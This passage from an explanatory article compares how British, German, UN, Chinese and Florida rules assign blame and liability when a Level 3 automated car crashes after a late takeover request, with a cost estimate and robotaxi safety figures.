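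Carmakers would pass the cost of liability on to buyers. Suppose that software errors cause one serious crash a year for every 2,000 cars, at an average cost of $400,000. That is $200 per car per year, or $2,000 over ten years, which a company could add to the price. Owners' insurance premiums should fall by a similar amount if their insurance had been covering the same losses. Owners would pay more overall mainly where victims now go without full compensation, so part of the higher price would cover losses that injured people already bear.

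Higher prices could still put off buyers, which would matter if the software saves lives. If a system cuts serious crashes by 40%, roughly the low end of Tesla's contested European figures, and liability reduced its users by a tenth, it would have to cut the remaining users' crashes by about 44% to prevent as many. Better monitoring might or might not achieve that. To find out, a legislature should compare crash rates and sales before and after such a rule, starting with one state or one type of road.

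The two law commissions declined to require every car to leave the traffic lane after a failed handover, partly because the rule could keep a useful technology from people for too long. That is a reason to accept some risk from imperfect software, but it isn't a reason to make the customer take the blame for that risk.

### When there is nobody to supervise

Driverless taxis have no supervising driver who could become inattentive. Under the British Act, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey, and the people inside are passengers. Staff may send the car guidance remotely, but if someone has to watch so they can brake or steer in an emergency, the commissions would count that as remote driving.

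Britain has moved faster on automated passenger services than on private cars. The part of the Act that covers permits for these services came into force on May 15, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). The government's safety consultation cites research by Waymo, the US robotaxi company, which found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles to January 2025. Those results come from one company in the places it chose to serve, but unlike Tesla's figures for FSD, they measure software with no driver in the car to correct it.

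### One crash, three seconds after the warning

In a hypothetical crash, a Level 3 car is travelling at 70 mph on a motorway while its driver reads the news on the built-in screen, as the system permits. The car detects a stopped van late and issues a takeover request. It hits the van three seconds and 94 metres later, when the driver has looked up and reached for the wheel but has not yet steered or braked. The table assumes that each law covers the car and that the British transition period is ten seconds.

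| Rule | Is the driver to blame? | Who else answers? |
|---|---|---|
| British Act, once in force | No, because the transition period hasn't ended | The company answers to the regulator, and the insurer pays the victims |
| German Road Traffic Act | Only if they hesitated culpably or ignored obvious signs before the request | The keeper is liable, and the keeper's insurer pays |
| UN Regulation 157 | It doesn't decide blame | The manufacturer, if the system didn't meet the standard |
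| China's 2026 guiding case | It doesn't settle this, because it concerns driver assistance | Other Chinese rules decide |
| Florida law | The system was the operator for traffic law, but a negligence claim is possible | The manufacturer, if the victim proves a defect |
| Widen and Koopman | No, because ten seconds haven't passed | The manufacturer, if a human who drove that way would be negligent |

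In Germany, the driver would have a good defence, because they responded at about the average speed in Zhang and colleagues' review and were allowed to read. In Britain, the driver wouldn't need to argue about reaction times, as long as the car's data showed when the request began.

If the car were Level 2, the driver would have been responsible in Britain, Germany, China and Florida even before the warning sounded. A court could still consider whether three seconds was enough, but it would also ask why the driver hadn't seen the van earlier. Reading the news, which was lawful in the Level 3 car, would be the main evidence of negligence. Under Widen and Koopman's proposal, the manufacturer would also have to explain why its monitoring had let the driver read.
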